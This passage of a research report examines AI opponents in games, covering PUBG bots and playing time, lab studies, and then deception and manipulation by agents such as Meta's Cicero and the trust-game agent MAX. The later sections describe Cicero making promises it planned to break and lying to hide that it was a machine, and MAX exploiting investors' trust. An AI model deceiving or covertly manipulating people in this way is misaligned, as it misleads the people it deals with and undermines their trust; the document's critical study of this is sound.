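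Many people stayed at home during the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a simple comparison of playing time before and after the bots arrived couldn't have separated their effect from the pandemic's. Difference-in-differences helps because both groups lived through the pandemic. Bots could also have increased play by filling empty places and starting matches sooner, but waiting times didn't measurably change, and the game already had about 190,000 to 310,000 people online at a typical moment.

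The effect is small in absolute terms. *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* estimates an increase of a quarter of a game and 2.5 minutes a week. Players who met bots had averaged only about 3.1 minutes a week beforehand. Either most of them hardly played, or the data cover only part of their play.

The two main percentages are also hard to reconcile. Matches became roughly a fifth shorter for players who met bots, so if they played 16.7% more games, their total playing time should have fallen slightly rather than risen by half.

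This is probably because the percentages come from models that use logarithms. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and many players played no games in a given week, so researchers often add 1 to each value first. If someone goes from no games to one 20-minute game, the change is log(2) − log(1) = 0.69 when measured in games and log(21) − log(1) = 3.04 when measured in minutes. Reading these figures as percentages would give increases of 69% and 304%.

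Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and also fit a model that handles zeros properly. It estimates that people played 78.1% more games, over four times the main figure of 16.7%. Allowing for shorter matches, that would mean roughly 40% more time spent playing. All the models show an increase in playing, but 16.7% isn't a reliable measure of its size.

### Did the bots cause the increase?

Players were counted as having met bots from the week of their first match with them, so all of them played that week, whereas some players in the comparison group might not have played at all. This probably exaggerates the first week's effect, so the figures for later weeks are more believable. For example, the share of a player's games that were with friends jumped by 34 percentage points in the first week, and for the next eight weeks it stayed 8 to 11 points above what the comparison would predict.

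People who play a lot have more chances to meet a bot. Yang and colleagues tested whether players' past habits predicted who would meet bots or when, and found no consistent pattern. But past habits don't predict every change in how much someone plays. If a friend persuades a player to take up the game again in June, for example, she will play more, both overall and with that friend, and be more likely to meet a bot, even if the bots have no effect on her.

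The researchers also calculated how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to undermine their findings. In the matched sample, the increase in playing time stops being statistically significant if a hidden factor could make one player's odds of joining bot matches 1.8 times those of a similar player. A friend's invitation could easily have that effect. The bots may well have made people play more, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would have provided.

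The comparison group may also have changed. If beginners moved to matches with bots, human-only matches may have become harder and less inviting, which would make the bots look more successful at increasing play than they were.

### How good were the bots, and did they learn?

University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes the bots as slightly worse than the average player, but they look much weaker on Yang and colleagues' own measure of skill. Because long shots are harder, the researchers measured the average distance at which someone eliminated opponents. The bots averaged under 3 metres in the game's world, and 92.5% of the sampled players had averaged more than this before the bots arrived. The bots might be better than this suggests if their developers made them fight at close range.

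It is unclear whether the bots learned their behaviour or followed rules. The online appendices describe them as having "learning capabilities" and being able to adapt in real time, but the source cited is a gaming news site, not the developers. The study is therefore good evidence about weak, disguised opponents, but not necessarily about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

A rule-based bot and a trained agent should have the same effect on a player if they make the same moves and are described to her in the same way. Training matters when it lets an agent do something that rules can't easily reproduce, such as driving a car very fast without appearing to follow a fixed path.

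### Why the two results need not conflict

The new opponents reduced engagement in the racing game and appear to have increased it in PUBG. Both results could be right, because they compare different things.

| | Racing game | PUBG |
|---|---|---|
| New opponents | AI-powered drivers | Weak bots |
| Compared with | Rule-based opponents | Matches with only people |
| Effect on competition | More intense | Probably easier for most players |
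| Average effect on playing time | Decrease | Increase |

A hypothetical beginner at a racing game finishes ahead of half her opponents when they are rule-based cars, but only a quarter when they are learned drivers. In PUBG, she wins a fifth of her fights when all her opponents are people, and two fifths when half of them are bots. She would do worse against the learned drivers and better once bots joined PUBG, so she might well respond to the two changes in opposite ways. Her chance of beating her opponents would matter more than their use of machine learning.

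This also fits the racing study's finding that people played most against AI opponents of similar ability. Effort tends to matter most in a close contest. On the Elo scale, a player rated 600 points below her opponent should score about 3% of the available points, and improving by 50 rating points raises that to only 4%. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement raises her expected score from 50% to 57%, so she has much more reason to practise if she cares about winning.

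A desire for close contests doesn't fully explain how bots affect playing time in PUBG, though. According to George Mason University, bots increased playing time at all skill levels, even though they made matches less even for skilled players. In one of the additional models, the estimated increase in games was only about a sixth smaller for experienced players than for novices. Yang suggests that bots keep beginners playing until they become worthy opponents for experienced players. But that could also benefit experienced players in matches without bots. Difference-in-differences would subtract any benefit shared by experienced players with and without bots, so Yang's suggestion can't easily explain the gap between them.

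What people believe about an opponent can also change how they play, as the auction experiment showed. PUBG players knew that bots might be present but usually couldn't identify them during a match. Racing players who were used to rule-based cars may have found it more obvious that a computer was driving.

### Confidence from ambiguous wins

Yang and colleagues suggest that the PUBG bots increased players' confidence. The bots were easy to beat but seemed human enough for a win to feel like an achievement. Players could take their wins as evidence that they were improving, which encouraged them to keep playing and made them feel more useful to their friends. Yang told George Mason University that people may value the achievement less if they "think the AI is obviously artificial."

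An example shows what this explanation requires. Suppose a beginner thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a good player. Good players win 60% of their fights against people, poor players win 30%, and both win 90% against bots. If she fights only people, a win raises her estimate to 67% and a loss lowers it to 36%. She is in fact a poor player, so she usually loses, and her estimate after one fight averages 45%.

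If bots replace half of her opponents, she wins 60% of her fights. If she doesn't know about the bots, she interprets wins and losses as before, and her estimate averages 55%. If she knows that half of her opponents are bots, a win raises her estimate only to 56%, because she may have beaten a bot. A loss lowers it to 38%, and the average is 49%.

Hidden bots can therefore make a poor player overconfident if she ignores the possibility of meeting one. If she allows for them correctly, they mainly make her results less informative. PUBG players knew about the bots, so this explanation is most plausible if they underestimated how many there were or paid more attention to wins than to losses. Their confidence could also rise with good reason if regular practice improved their play.

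Yang and colleagues also consider whether bots could instead reduce players' confidence and drive them away, since players who can't tell whether they beat a person or a bot might assume it was a bot and give themselves no credit. The increase in play is evidence against this being the main effect, but it doesn't show that confidence caused the increase.

The researchers inferred confidence from the distance at which players eliminated their opponents, instead of asking players how confident they felt. They reasoned that people who shoot well feel more capable. But shooting distance measures performance, and a player might hit more distant targets because the targets have become easier, without feeling any more confident.

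The analysis of confidence also has a technical problem. It covers all 136,728 combinations of player and week, but average match length was available for only 50,353 of them, presumably because the players didn't play in the other weeks. They would have no average shooting distance for those weeks either. If the analysis treats the missing distances as zero, shooting distance and playing time will rise and fall together regardless of how confident players are.

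The researchers also interviewed ten players who had each played at least ten matches with bots and ten without. Several described a boost from easy wins, and one used bot matches to recover after a run of bad games, which directly supports the confidence theory. But the players also liked bot matches because they felt less pressure and could try new weapons and tactics. This explanation doesn't depend on mistaking bots for people, since someone can enjoy a relaxed match while knowing that many of the opponents are bots.

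Each participant had played at least twenty matches, so the interviews leave out people who quit early, including any beginners who left because the bots made them feel patronised. Even if the bots raise players' confidence, that doesn't settle whether a studio wrongs them by hiding the bots.

### When a rival's success costs money

Laboratory experiments can control a rival's performance much more precisely. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) draws on two experiments with 60 people each, the first of which Kshirsagar and colleagues reported in 2019. In both, each participant worked beside a robotic arm for ten two-minute rounds. Participants counted the letter Gs in strings of characters and put a block in one of three bins to give their answer. The robot did the same task separately.

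Each round offered a prize of between 10 cents and $3.90. Let h be the person's score, r the robot's score and p the person's chance of winning the prize. In the 2019 experiment,

p = (h − r + 50) / 100

so the robot's success reduced the person's chance. In the second experiment,

p = (h + r) / 100

so the robot's success increased it. In both experiments, one more correct answer from the person raised the chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who cared only about expected money would therefore have the same reason to work however well the robot did.

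Dreyfuss and colleagues expected people to respond to the robot anyway, because they dislike disappointment. In a simple version of their theory, someone with a chance p of winning a prize v expects pv on average. She is disappointed by pv if she loses and pleasantly surprised by (1 − p)v if she wins. Multiplied by their probabilities, these both come to p(1 − p)v. If disappointment feels worse than an equal surprise feels good, the two don't cancel, and the value of entering the contest is

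pv − k p(1 − p)v − the cost of effort

where k measures the extra weight of disappointment. Another correct answer is then worth

0.01 × v × [1 − k(1 − 2p)]

before she subtracts the effort it takes. Suppose the prize is $2 and k is 0.5. A person who scores 30 in the 2019 experiment has a 70% chance if the robot scores 10, and another correct answer is worth 2.4 cents to her. If the robot scores 50, her chance falls to 30% and another correct answer is worth only 1.6 cents. When she already expects to lose, losing is less disappointing, so she has less reason to work hard to avoid it.

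The results broadly agreed with the theory. In the 2019 experiment, people scored 0.043 fewer points for each extra point the robot scored. When the robot's success helped them, they scored 0.023 more points for each one, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The difference between the two effects was nearly three times its standard error. The discouragement disappeared, and may have reversed, when the robot's success no longer cost people money.

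The effect on work was small, since a robot would have to score more than 20 extra points to lower a person's score by one. Money also had little effect. In each experiment, a $1 larger prize raised scores by only about a third of a point. The effects on how people saw themselves and the robot were larger. The following figures show how many standard deviations each rating changed when the robot's score rose by one standard deviation.

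| Rating | Robot's success costs the person | Robot's success helps the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own competence | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| How likeable the robot is | −0.23 | +0.34 |
| Robot's competence | +0.48 | +0.48 |

In both experiments, people felt less competent when the robot was better, but this effect was much smaller when the robot's success helped them. People can therefore lose confidence and still work almost as hard.

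An opponent in a competitive game resembles the 2019 robot because its success reduces the person's chance of winning. However, the robot worked alone and never responded to the person, whereas a Go agent responds to its opponent's moves. Effort in these experiments also always raised the chance of winning by the same amount. Against an overwhelmingly strong game agent, extra effort may barely improve that chance, so people could be more discouraged.

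The second experiment suggests a possible remedy, which is to reward a player for lasting longer or driving a faster lap against a strong agent, so that the agent's strength wouldn't keep her from earning the reward. Studios would need to test this in a game, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two payment rules. The experiments ran one after the other, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

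### Do people enjoy machine opponents less?

*Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared competing against people with competing against computers, and combined 25 suitable estimates from nine of them. On average, people responded more favourably to human opponents, by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). If the scores follow a bell curve, someone with an average response to a human opponent would score higher than about 74% of people facing a computer.

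This average combines several measures. The difference was 0.44 for motivation, 1.09 for how positive people felt and 1.23 for arousal, which includes physical signs of excitement such as heart rate. The arousal figure comes from only two studies, by closely connected research teams. Excitement isn't always pleasant, so arousal is a doubtful measure of enjoyment.

Ito concludes that believing the opponent is a computer is enough to reduce enjoyment. But the combined figure doesn't isolate the effect of this belief, because in three of the nine studies people faced opponents that really were different. Those studies supplied 15 of the 25 estimates, with a simple average of 1.12. In the other six studies, researchers changed what people believed by misleading at least some of them about who controlled the opponent. Those ten estimates average 0.44. The two sets of studies also used different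 measures, so this comparison is rough, but the effect of belief alone is probably smaller than the combined figure.

People who enjoy an opponent less may still want to play it again. Two of the papers in Ito's analysis offered participants a rematch. In one, people were clearly keener to play again when they believed their opponent was human. In the other paper's three experiments, the differences were close to zero.

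Most of the studies described the opponent only as a "computer", and 11 of the 20 used abstract or economic games such as matching pennies. Many of these computer players were much simpler than the agents people face now. People might enjoy playing a modern agent more because it plays more like a person, or less because it almost never loses.

### What professionals report

For top players, playing a superhuman agent can feel very different from losing to a video-game bot. Dong Kim was the best of the four professionals who played poker against Libratus, but he still lost more than $85,000 in chips. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* reports that he felt as if he was playing against someone who could see his cards, though he said he wasn't accusing the program of cheating.

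Others have reacted more positively. The Decoder reports that Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue, now emphasises learning from artificial intelligence. Magnus Carlsen, who could study AlphaZero's ideas without having to lose to it, called the program a hero because he learned so much from it.

These personal accounts are good evidence of how particular people felt or remember feeling, and they suggest reactions that researchers should include in questionnaires, such as the suspicion of being cheated. They can't show how common those reactions are, partly because journalists are more likely to quote a champion who says something dramatic than one who was little affected. Professionals' income and reputation may also depend on the game, so they may react differently from people who play for fun.

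A player's career decisions are even harder to interpret. If a champion retires after losing to a program and mentions the program as a reason, it may have mattered a great deal to him. But age, health, money and rivalry with other people can matter too, and nobody knows whether he would have kept playing if the program had never existed.

### From playing time to wellbeing

Both field studies recorded only what people did in a game, so they can't show how those people's lives or moods changed. More playing time could accompany better or worse wellbeing. Someone may play more because she has made friends in the game, or because she is unhappy and wants an escape. In the second case, a simple correlation could make the game look harmful even though the unhappiness led to the playing.

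The effect of extra play on wellbeing probably also depends on what it replaces, such as television, sleep or dinner with a friend. The estimated increase in PUBG playing time, 2.5 minutes a week, seems too small for this to matter much. What happens during the game could matter more, such as whether a beginner is humiliated or laughs with teammates.

Yang and colleagues counted two people as friends if they repeatedly joined the same team, so the increase in playing with friends, though it seems encouraging, doesn't show how close those friendships were. Such pairs might include a brother and sister who live far apart, or two strangers who met online and barely speak.

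The estimated increase in PUBG playing time was almost the same when the researchers left out the top 5% of players, so the result didn't come from a few very heavy players. But the bots could still have harmed some of the heaviest players, because the average would hardly change if bots made one player in a thousand play compulsively.

To measure an agent's effect on wellbeing, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to play a weak, evenly matched or very strong version for several weeks, and describe the agent to all of them in the same way. They would give everyone the same wellbeing questionnaire before, during and after those weeks, and separately record playing time, enjoyment and confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions, they would need about 1,570 people in each group. They would also need to keep questioning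 volunteers who stopped playing, because a survey of current players would leave out anyone who had quit because of the agent.

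## When influence becomes deception or manipulation

Deception and manipulation depend on how an agent influences people, not only on how they feel afterwards. A wellbeing study could therefore show whether an agent leaves its opponents better or worse off, but not whether the agent deceives or manipulates them. For example, a player can feel bad after losing fairly, or good after being tricked without noticing.

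### Deception and hidden information

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and the outcome it was optimised for explains this pattern, even if it has no beliefs or goals of its own. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory, which comes from research on animal deception.

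Hiding information is not deception in this sense. A poker player who keeps her cards face down gives nobody a false belief. Bluffing is harder to classify. Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffs as deception, but in the simple bluffing game described earlier, one in three of an equilibrium agent's bets is a bluff, and an opponent who knows this has no false belief about the odds. The agent profits from that opponent's uncertainty. The same bluff can deceive another opponent who concludes from the bet that the agent must have a strong hand, and the agent then profits from the mistake.

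### Three ideas of manipulation

Philosophers disagree more about manipulation than about deception. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most theories into three groups, according to whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. A card player uses trickery if she pretends to be upset about her hand, and pressure if she says that only a coward would fold.

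In one influential theory from the first group, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective they can't see. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though their targets usually know what is going on. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but fallible sign of manipulation.

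Noggle's own theory is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a choice against one's better judgement. This fits many cases, but good chess players routinely induce mistakes, so on this theory every trap set by the Leela odds bots might be manipulative. That would be odd if manipulation were always wrong, but the encyclopedia entry suggests that trickery in games may not be wrong at all.

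Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will succeed. He instead lists factors that affect how manipulative influence is, including how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation. This helps explain why a bluff seems acceptable from a poker player but not from a doctor.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition either, but their 2023 paper identifies four things to look for:

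- *Incentive*: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: we can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
- *Harm*: on one proposal the paper discusses, the person would have been better off overall without the action.

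A system can meet one criterion without meeting another, for example when it has an incentive but never learns to act on it. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking players whether an agent tried to change their behaviour may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not understand a network's tactics.

### A bluff, a false friend and a weak bot

Agents from earlier in the report show how the criteria work in games. MAX made large repayments in the trust game, then stopped repaying. The weak bot is unlabeled and misses most of its shots so that beginners keep playing.

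| | Poker bluff | MAX | Unlabelled weak bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if folds raised the agent's reward | Yes, because it earned more when people invested more | None for a bot without a reward |
| Intent | Yes, if it bets in order to make people fold | Yes, in a behavioural sense | The studio's, not the bot's |
| Covertness | The hand is hidden, but the tactic is famous | The repayments are visible, but their purpose is not | The bot's identity is hidden |
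| Harm | Chips that the player put at risk | A possible loss on the investment | Unclear |

MAX comes closest to manipulation. Its early repayments were real and it never promised to continue them, but they encouraged investors to expect more of the same. Their purpose was to raise later investments, since they would only have cost MAX money if investors were going to send large sums anyway. A person who behaved this way would be exploiting trust. However, the rules openly allowed the trustee to keep everything, which is the strongest point in MAX's defence.

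The criteria seem to miss the weak bot because the studio, not the bot, has the incentive and the plan. Players may also come to believe that they beat another person. If this is deception, the studio is responsible for it and only uses the bot to carry it out. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, so their criteria understandably fit this case less well.

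When players know that bots may be present, as in PUBG, the influence is less covert. It still isn't fully open, because players can't tell which of their wins were against people.

### How Cicero connected its messages to its plans

The best-studied case of possible deception by a game agent is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. They usually need allies to make progress, but no agreement is binding.

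Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner. The language model learned to write messages from about 12.9 million that people sent in 40,408 games. By itself, such a model would imitate what people say without connecting it to a plan. The researchers therefore labelled each message with an *intent*, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation stopped there. They produced the labels with another model, trained on conversations that appeared truthful. From the labelled messages, the language model could learn which messages go with which moves. During a game, the planner supplies the intended moves and the language model writes a message to match.

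To choose its moves, the planner first predicts what the other players will do. It starts with τ, the probability that a person would make a move given the board and the conversation, and adjusts this for how much the move would benefit that player:

predicted probability of a move ∝ τ × exp(Q / λ)

Q is the expected value of the move, and λ determines how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people in England's position keep their word 80% of the time, but an attack would raise England's expected score by 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the formula predicts a 40% chance of attack. At λ = 0.02, the chance rises to 97%, because the gain now counts for much more than the habit of keeping promises. Cicero repeats this calculation for both players in a pair until their predictions are consistent with each other. It doesn't separately judge whether a message is a lie.

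Cicero then picks the move with the highest value of u + λ log τ, where u is its own expected score and τ is now the chance that a person would make that move after the same conversation. The second term favors moves that fit what Cicero has said, but λ is only 0.003 for this step. If the conversation makes one move ten times less likely than another, the penalty is about 0.007 on a scale where the whole score is 1. Cicero will therefore choose the move that fits the conversation less well if its expected score is higher by more than that small amount.

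One of Cicero's filters removes messages that conflict with its planned moves, and another removes those that would lower its expected score, such as a warning to the player it is about to attack. The second filter can let Cicero mislead people without saying anything false, because it withholds truths that would hurt its position. Cicero also revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise that seems sincere can become false before the turn ends.

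### Forty anonymous games

Meta entered Cicero in an online league from August to October 2022. Cicero played 40 games with five-minute negotiations against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that Cicero was in their games. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the researchers didn't tell them because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and thought that players who recognised it would treat it differently. In earlier experiments without messages, several people said they had tried to find the agent so that they could attack it. After the league games, the researchers told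 everyone about Cicero and asked permission to publish their conversations.

No player sent a message during the games suggesting that they thought they were playing an AI, although one voiced a suspicion after a game. Time pressure may have helped the AI go undetected, since people also make odd mistakes when they have five minutes to negotiate with six others.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also promoted Cicero's use of honesty as a tactic. Its researchers, writing as MetaAI_Official in an online discussion, said Cicero might change its planned moves but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

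Park and colleagues examined Meta's own game records and found examples that seem to contradict this. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Cicero had already planned the betrayal when it made the promise to England, so a change of mind can't easily explain that promise.

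In the same game, Cicero also agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. This example is weaker evidence of deception because Cicero may have planned to keep the agreement at the time it made it.

After Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero was probably imitating its training data, in which people must often have explained absences in similar ways. The lie didn't concern a move, so there was no plan for it to match. If it made the other player more trusting, that influence may have been incidental, but the lie also helped conceal that Cicero was a machine, as the researchers had chosen to do.

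Imperfect filtering could also explain some of Cicero's false promises. Cicero had a filter for messages that conflicted with its plans, but in a test on about 1,000 messages, the filter caught 65% of the conflicting ones. Cicero could therefore send a promise that contradicted its plan even if nothing in its training had favoured lying. Bakhtin and colleagues add that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, and didn't model how it might change a relationship over the rest of the game. It could therefore plan a trick within one turn, but not a long confidence trick.

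These details matter more for whether Cicero lied intentionally than for whether it deceived people. A player who leaves a border undefended because of a false promise is worse off whatever caused the promise. The North Sea example is good evidence that Cicero sometimes deceived people, as Park and colleagues define deception, but it doesn't show how often. Missoula Current quotes Park as saying that Cicero had become "a master of deception", but striking examples from a large set of messages can't support a claim about its overall skill.

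### Counting the broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero misled people and how well it persuaded them. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they would face Cicero but had to guess which countries it controlled. They recorded their planned moves before each negotiation, marked their own lies and flagged messages from others that they found suspicious.

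The researchers trained a program to turn messages into the moves they described. It counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it, and persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
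| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke commitments to them about half as often as other people did. The players' suspicion was a poor guide to lying. Of the messages people sent one another, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients flagged 162 as suspicious, but only five were in both groups. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

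People also lied to Cicero more often than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent, most of which went to Cicero. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, which lowers the ratio between the rates from about six to less than three.

The program's counts are rough. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the commitments it flagged as broken had actually been broken, and it missed 29% of the broken ones. It could detect a false promise about a particular move but not a false offer of friendship. Because it looked back only one message, it could easily miss premeditated tricks that unfold over a longer conversation, like the one in the North Sea.

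Telling people about Cicero may also have affected the results. People who expect a machine might distrust its messages and ignore its advice, so Cicero could have been more persuasive in Meta's anonymous league. The 2024 experiment had no group that was unaware of Cicero.

Still, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which suggests that it didn't need to be especially persuasive. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played one another with different kinds of communication. The most useful kind gained a copy an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which could have been due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained it an estimated 2.8. Communication with people may matter more, but Cicero's success probably came mostly from its choice of moves.

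The two papers are compatible. Cicero sometimes made promises it was already planning to break, and it probably broke specific promises less often than people did. Calling Cicero "largely honest" is defensible as a comparison with other Diplomacy players. It is much harder to defend the stronger claim, which Park and colleagues attribute to a member of Meta's team, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

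### Newer language models

Cicero dates from 2022, and much stronger language models can now play similar games. But *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) explains why it is difficult to compare them directly with people. Many tests have models play one another, so they show which model deceives other models best. An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues mixed people and models in Mafia, a game in which a secret minority tries to avoid discovery. The players had to take turns speaking, which may have suited the models better than an ordinary conversation with interruptions.

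*Hidden in Plain Text* compares separate games of Mafia played by people and by language models. A program reads the transcripts and tries to identify the secret players, and the researchers use its accuracy to measure how well those players hid. This method measures people and models in the same way, but it can't show what a person playing against the model would have believed, or whether she would have voted differently.

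Experiments outside games measure changes in belief more directly. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Shen and colleagues found that conversational agents with hidden incentives could change people's beliefs while giving everyday advice. Unlike players in Mafia, who expect lies, those people expected help. Researchers could run a similar experiment in a game by asking players whom they suspect before and after each conversation, then comparing human and machine opponents that were described to players in the same way.

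### Does agreeing to play mean agreeing to be deceived?

Even if Cicero deceived its opponents, they were playing a game famous for betrayal. One might therefore argue:

1. People who choose to play a game accept that opponents may mislead them in ways that the rules allow.
2. The agent misleads them only in those ways.
3. Misleading someone in a way that they have accepted doesn't wrong them.
4. So the agent's deception doesn't wrong them.

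An agent is presumably not responsible for its actions in the way a person is, so the conclusion is best understood as a claim about the people who built or deployed the agent.

The argument is convincing for an ordinary bluff. Poker would be a much worse game if nobody could bluff, and all players have the same permission to do it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, but a poker player can know that bluffs will happen without knowing when, and she accepts the practice in advance.

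The second premise rules out more than cheating. Diplomacy's rules let players lie about their plans, but it is less clear that they allow a made-up story about a girlfriend. Human players may tell such stories too, so the answer depends partly on what a community of players accepts.

Someone could also accept lies from people but not from machines, because a person who lies in Diplomacy risks her reputation and can be fooled in return. A defender of the argument can reply that players in an anonymous league don't normally get to approve their opponents, and already accept strangers of unknown ability, including professionals who have studied thousands of games.

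That reply works for an opponent's strength, but not for everything players care about. Some people in Meta's earlier experiments tried to find the agent and attack it, so its identity clearly mattered to how they wanted to play. Permission to publish a conversation also can't count as consent to a game that is already over. The website's general notice about AI research gave users some warning, which is a partial defence for Meta. That defence is much stronger when players know they may face a machine in that particular game, which the disclosure duty discussed earlier would usually help make clear.

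People who consent to a game may also not be consenting to its effects on the rest of their lives. A poker player who bets $20 accepts that she might lose it to a bluff. Suppose an agent deliberately loses small pots to keep her playing until three in the morning. She agreed to risk her money, but not to be kept up late. One could object that adults know games take time and can stop whenever they like. This is reasonable when a close match simply makes them want another, but less convincing when a company rewards an agent for keeping people at the table and hides that goal, because the player thinks both sides are trying to win.

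This distinction helps in judging the weak bot. Missing a shot breaks no rule of the game, but the bot misses because the studio wants the player to keep playing, not as a tactic for winning. Consent to competitive tricks therefore doesn't cover these misses, though players might happily agree to easy opponents if the studio asked them.

Children raise a further problem because they may not understand what they are accepting. An eight-year-old can understand a card game in which everyone hides their hand, and learning to spot a bluff is part of the fun. But the same child may not understand that a friendly opponent is a program, or that a company designed it to encourage another hour of play. A parent can sometimes consent for the child, if the parent knows these things. The argument from consent therefore works for simple tricks with low stakes, but is much weaker for children when money,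 long playing times or hidden identities are involved.

### Who is responsible?

If an opponent's influence wrongs someone, the blame could fall on the agent's designers, the company that put it in the game, or nobody. The encyclopedia entry considers an algorithm that tries many features and keeps those that change users' behaviour. It might select tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that the algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Another is that it is manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to keep it from using such tactics.

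The second response suits questions of responsibility better. Carroll and colleagues say that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility for its safety. Designers choose the reward, decide whose behaviour to train on and can test for foreseeable tactics. Meta's researchers clearly foresaw the general risk, since Brown and colleagues warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards an objective, and call for more research before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

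The company that runs the game decides whether players know about the agent, what stakes they play for and whether children can join. If a poker site takes a research agent that trained with play money and secretly enters it in real-money games, the site is more responsible than the agent's designers for what players lose. If the designers knew that the agent had learned to exploit tired players and didn't tell the site, they share the blame. A person who secretly runs a bot from her own account is responsible too, even if she built neither the bot nor the game.

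Sometimes nobody is to blame at first. A studio could test an agent carefully and still not discover that its style makes a few players unusually obsessive. Once the studio learns this, however, it is responsible for whether it keeps the agent unchanged.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

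The word "purposefully" doesn't necessarily exclude tactics that an agent learned by itself. When the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed a notion of intent that doesn't require human-like reasoning. It would cover systematic behaviour that serves an objective, but not behaviour that manipulates someone by chance. The Act's final text covers practices that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape the ban merely by saying that it didn't want to distort anyone's behaviour.

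A bluff in a friendly game would not meet the test because it causes no significant harm. A poker agent that takes someone's savings might cause such harm, but it would still be hard to argue that ordinary bluffing impairs a player's ability to make an informed decision when everyone knows the rules. A hidden tactic for keeping a losing player at the table would be much more likely to meet the test.

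Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a game that analyses individual children's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. This describes a game's reward system more than an opponent, but a trained opponent that chose when to let a child win could serve the same purpose, and there is no obvious reason to treat it differently. A bot that occasionally lets any beginner win is much further from the example, and it may not count as an AI system if it follows only fixed rules.

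The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers less protection against an agent's moves. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Capturing a stone or raising a bet normally has no such effect outside the game, even though the agent chooses its move automatically and the player's history could be personal data. A large bet for real money is a harder case, although the player's own call and the agreed rules also contribute to any loss. Article 22 would more plausibly apply if software automatically closed a player's account and confiscated her balance for suspected cheating.

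### Rewarding good manners

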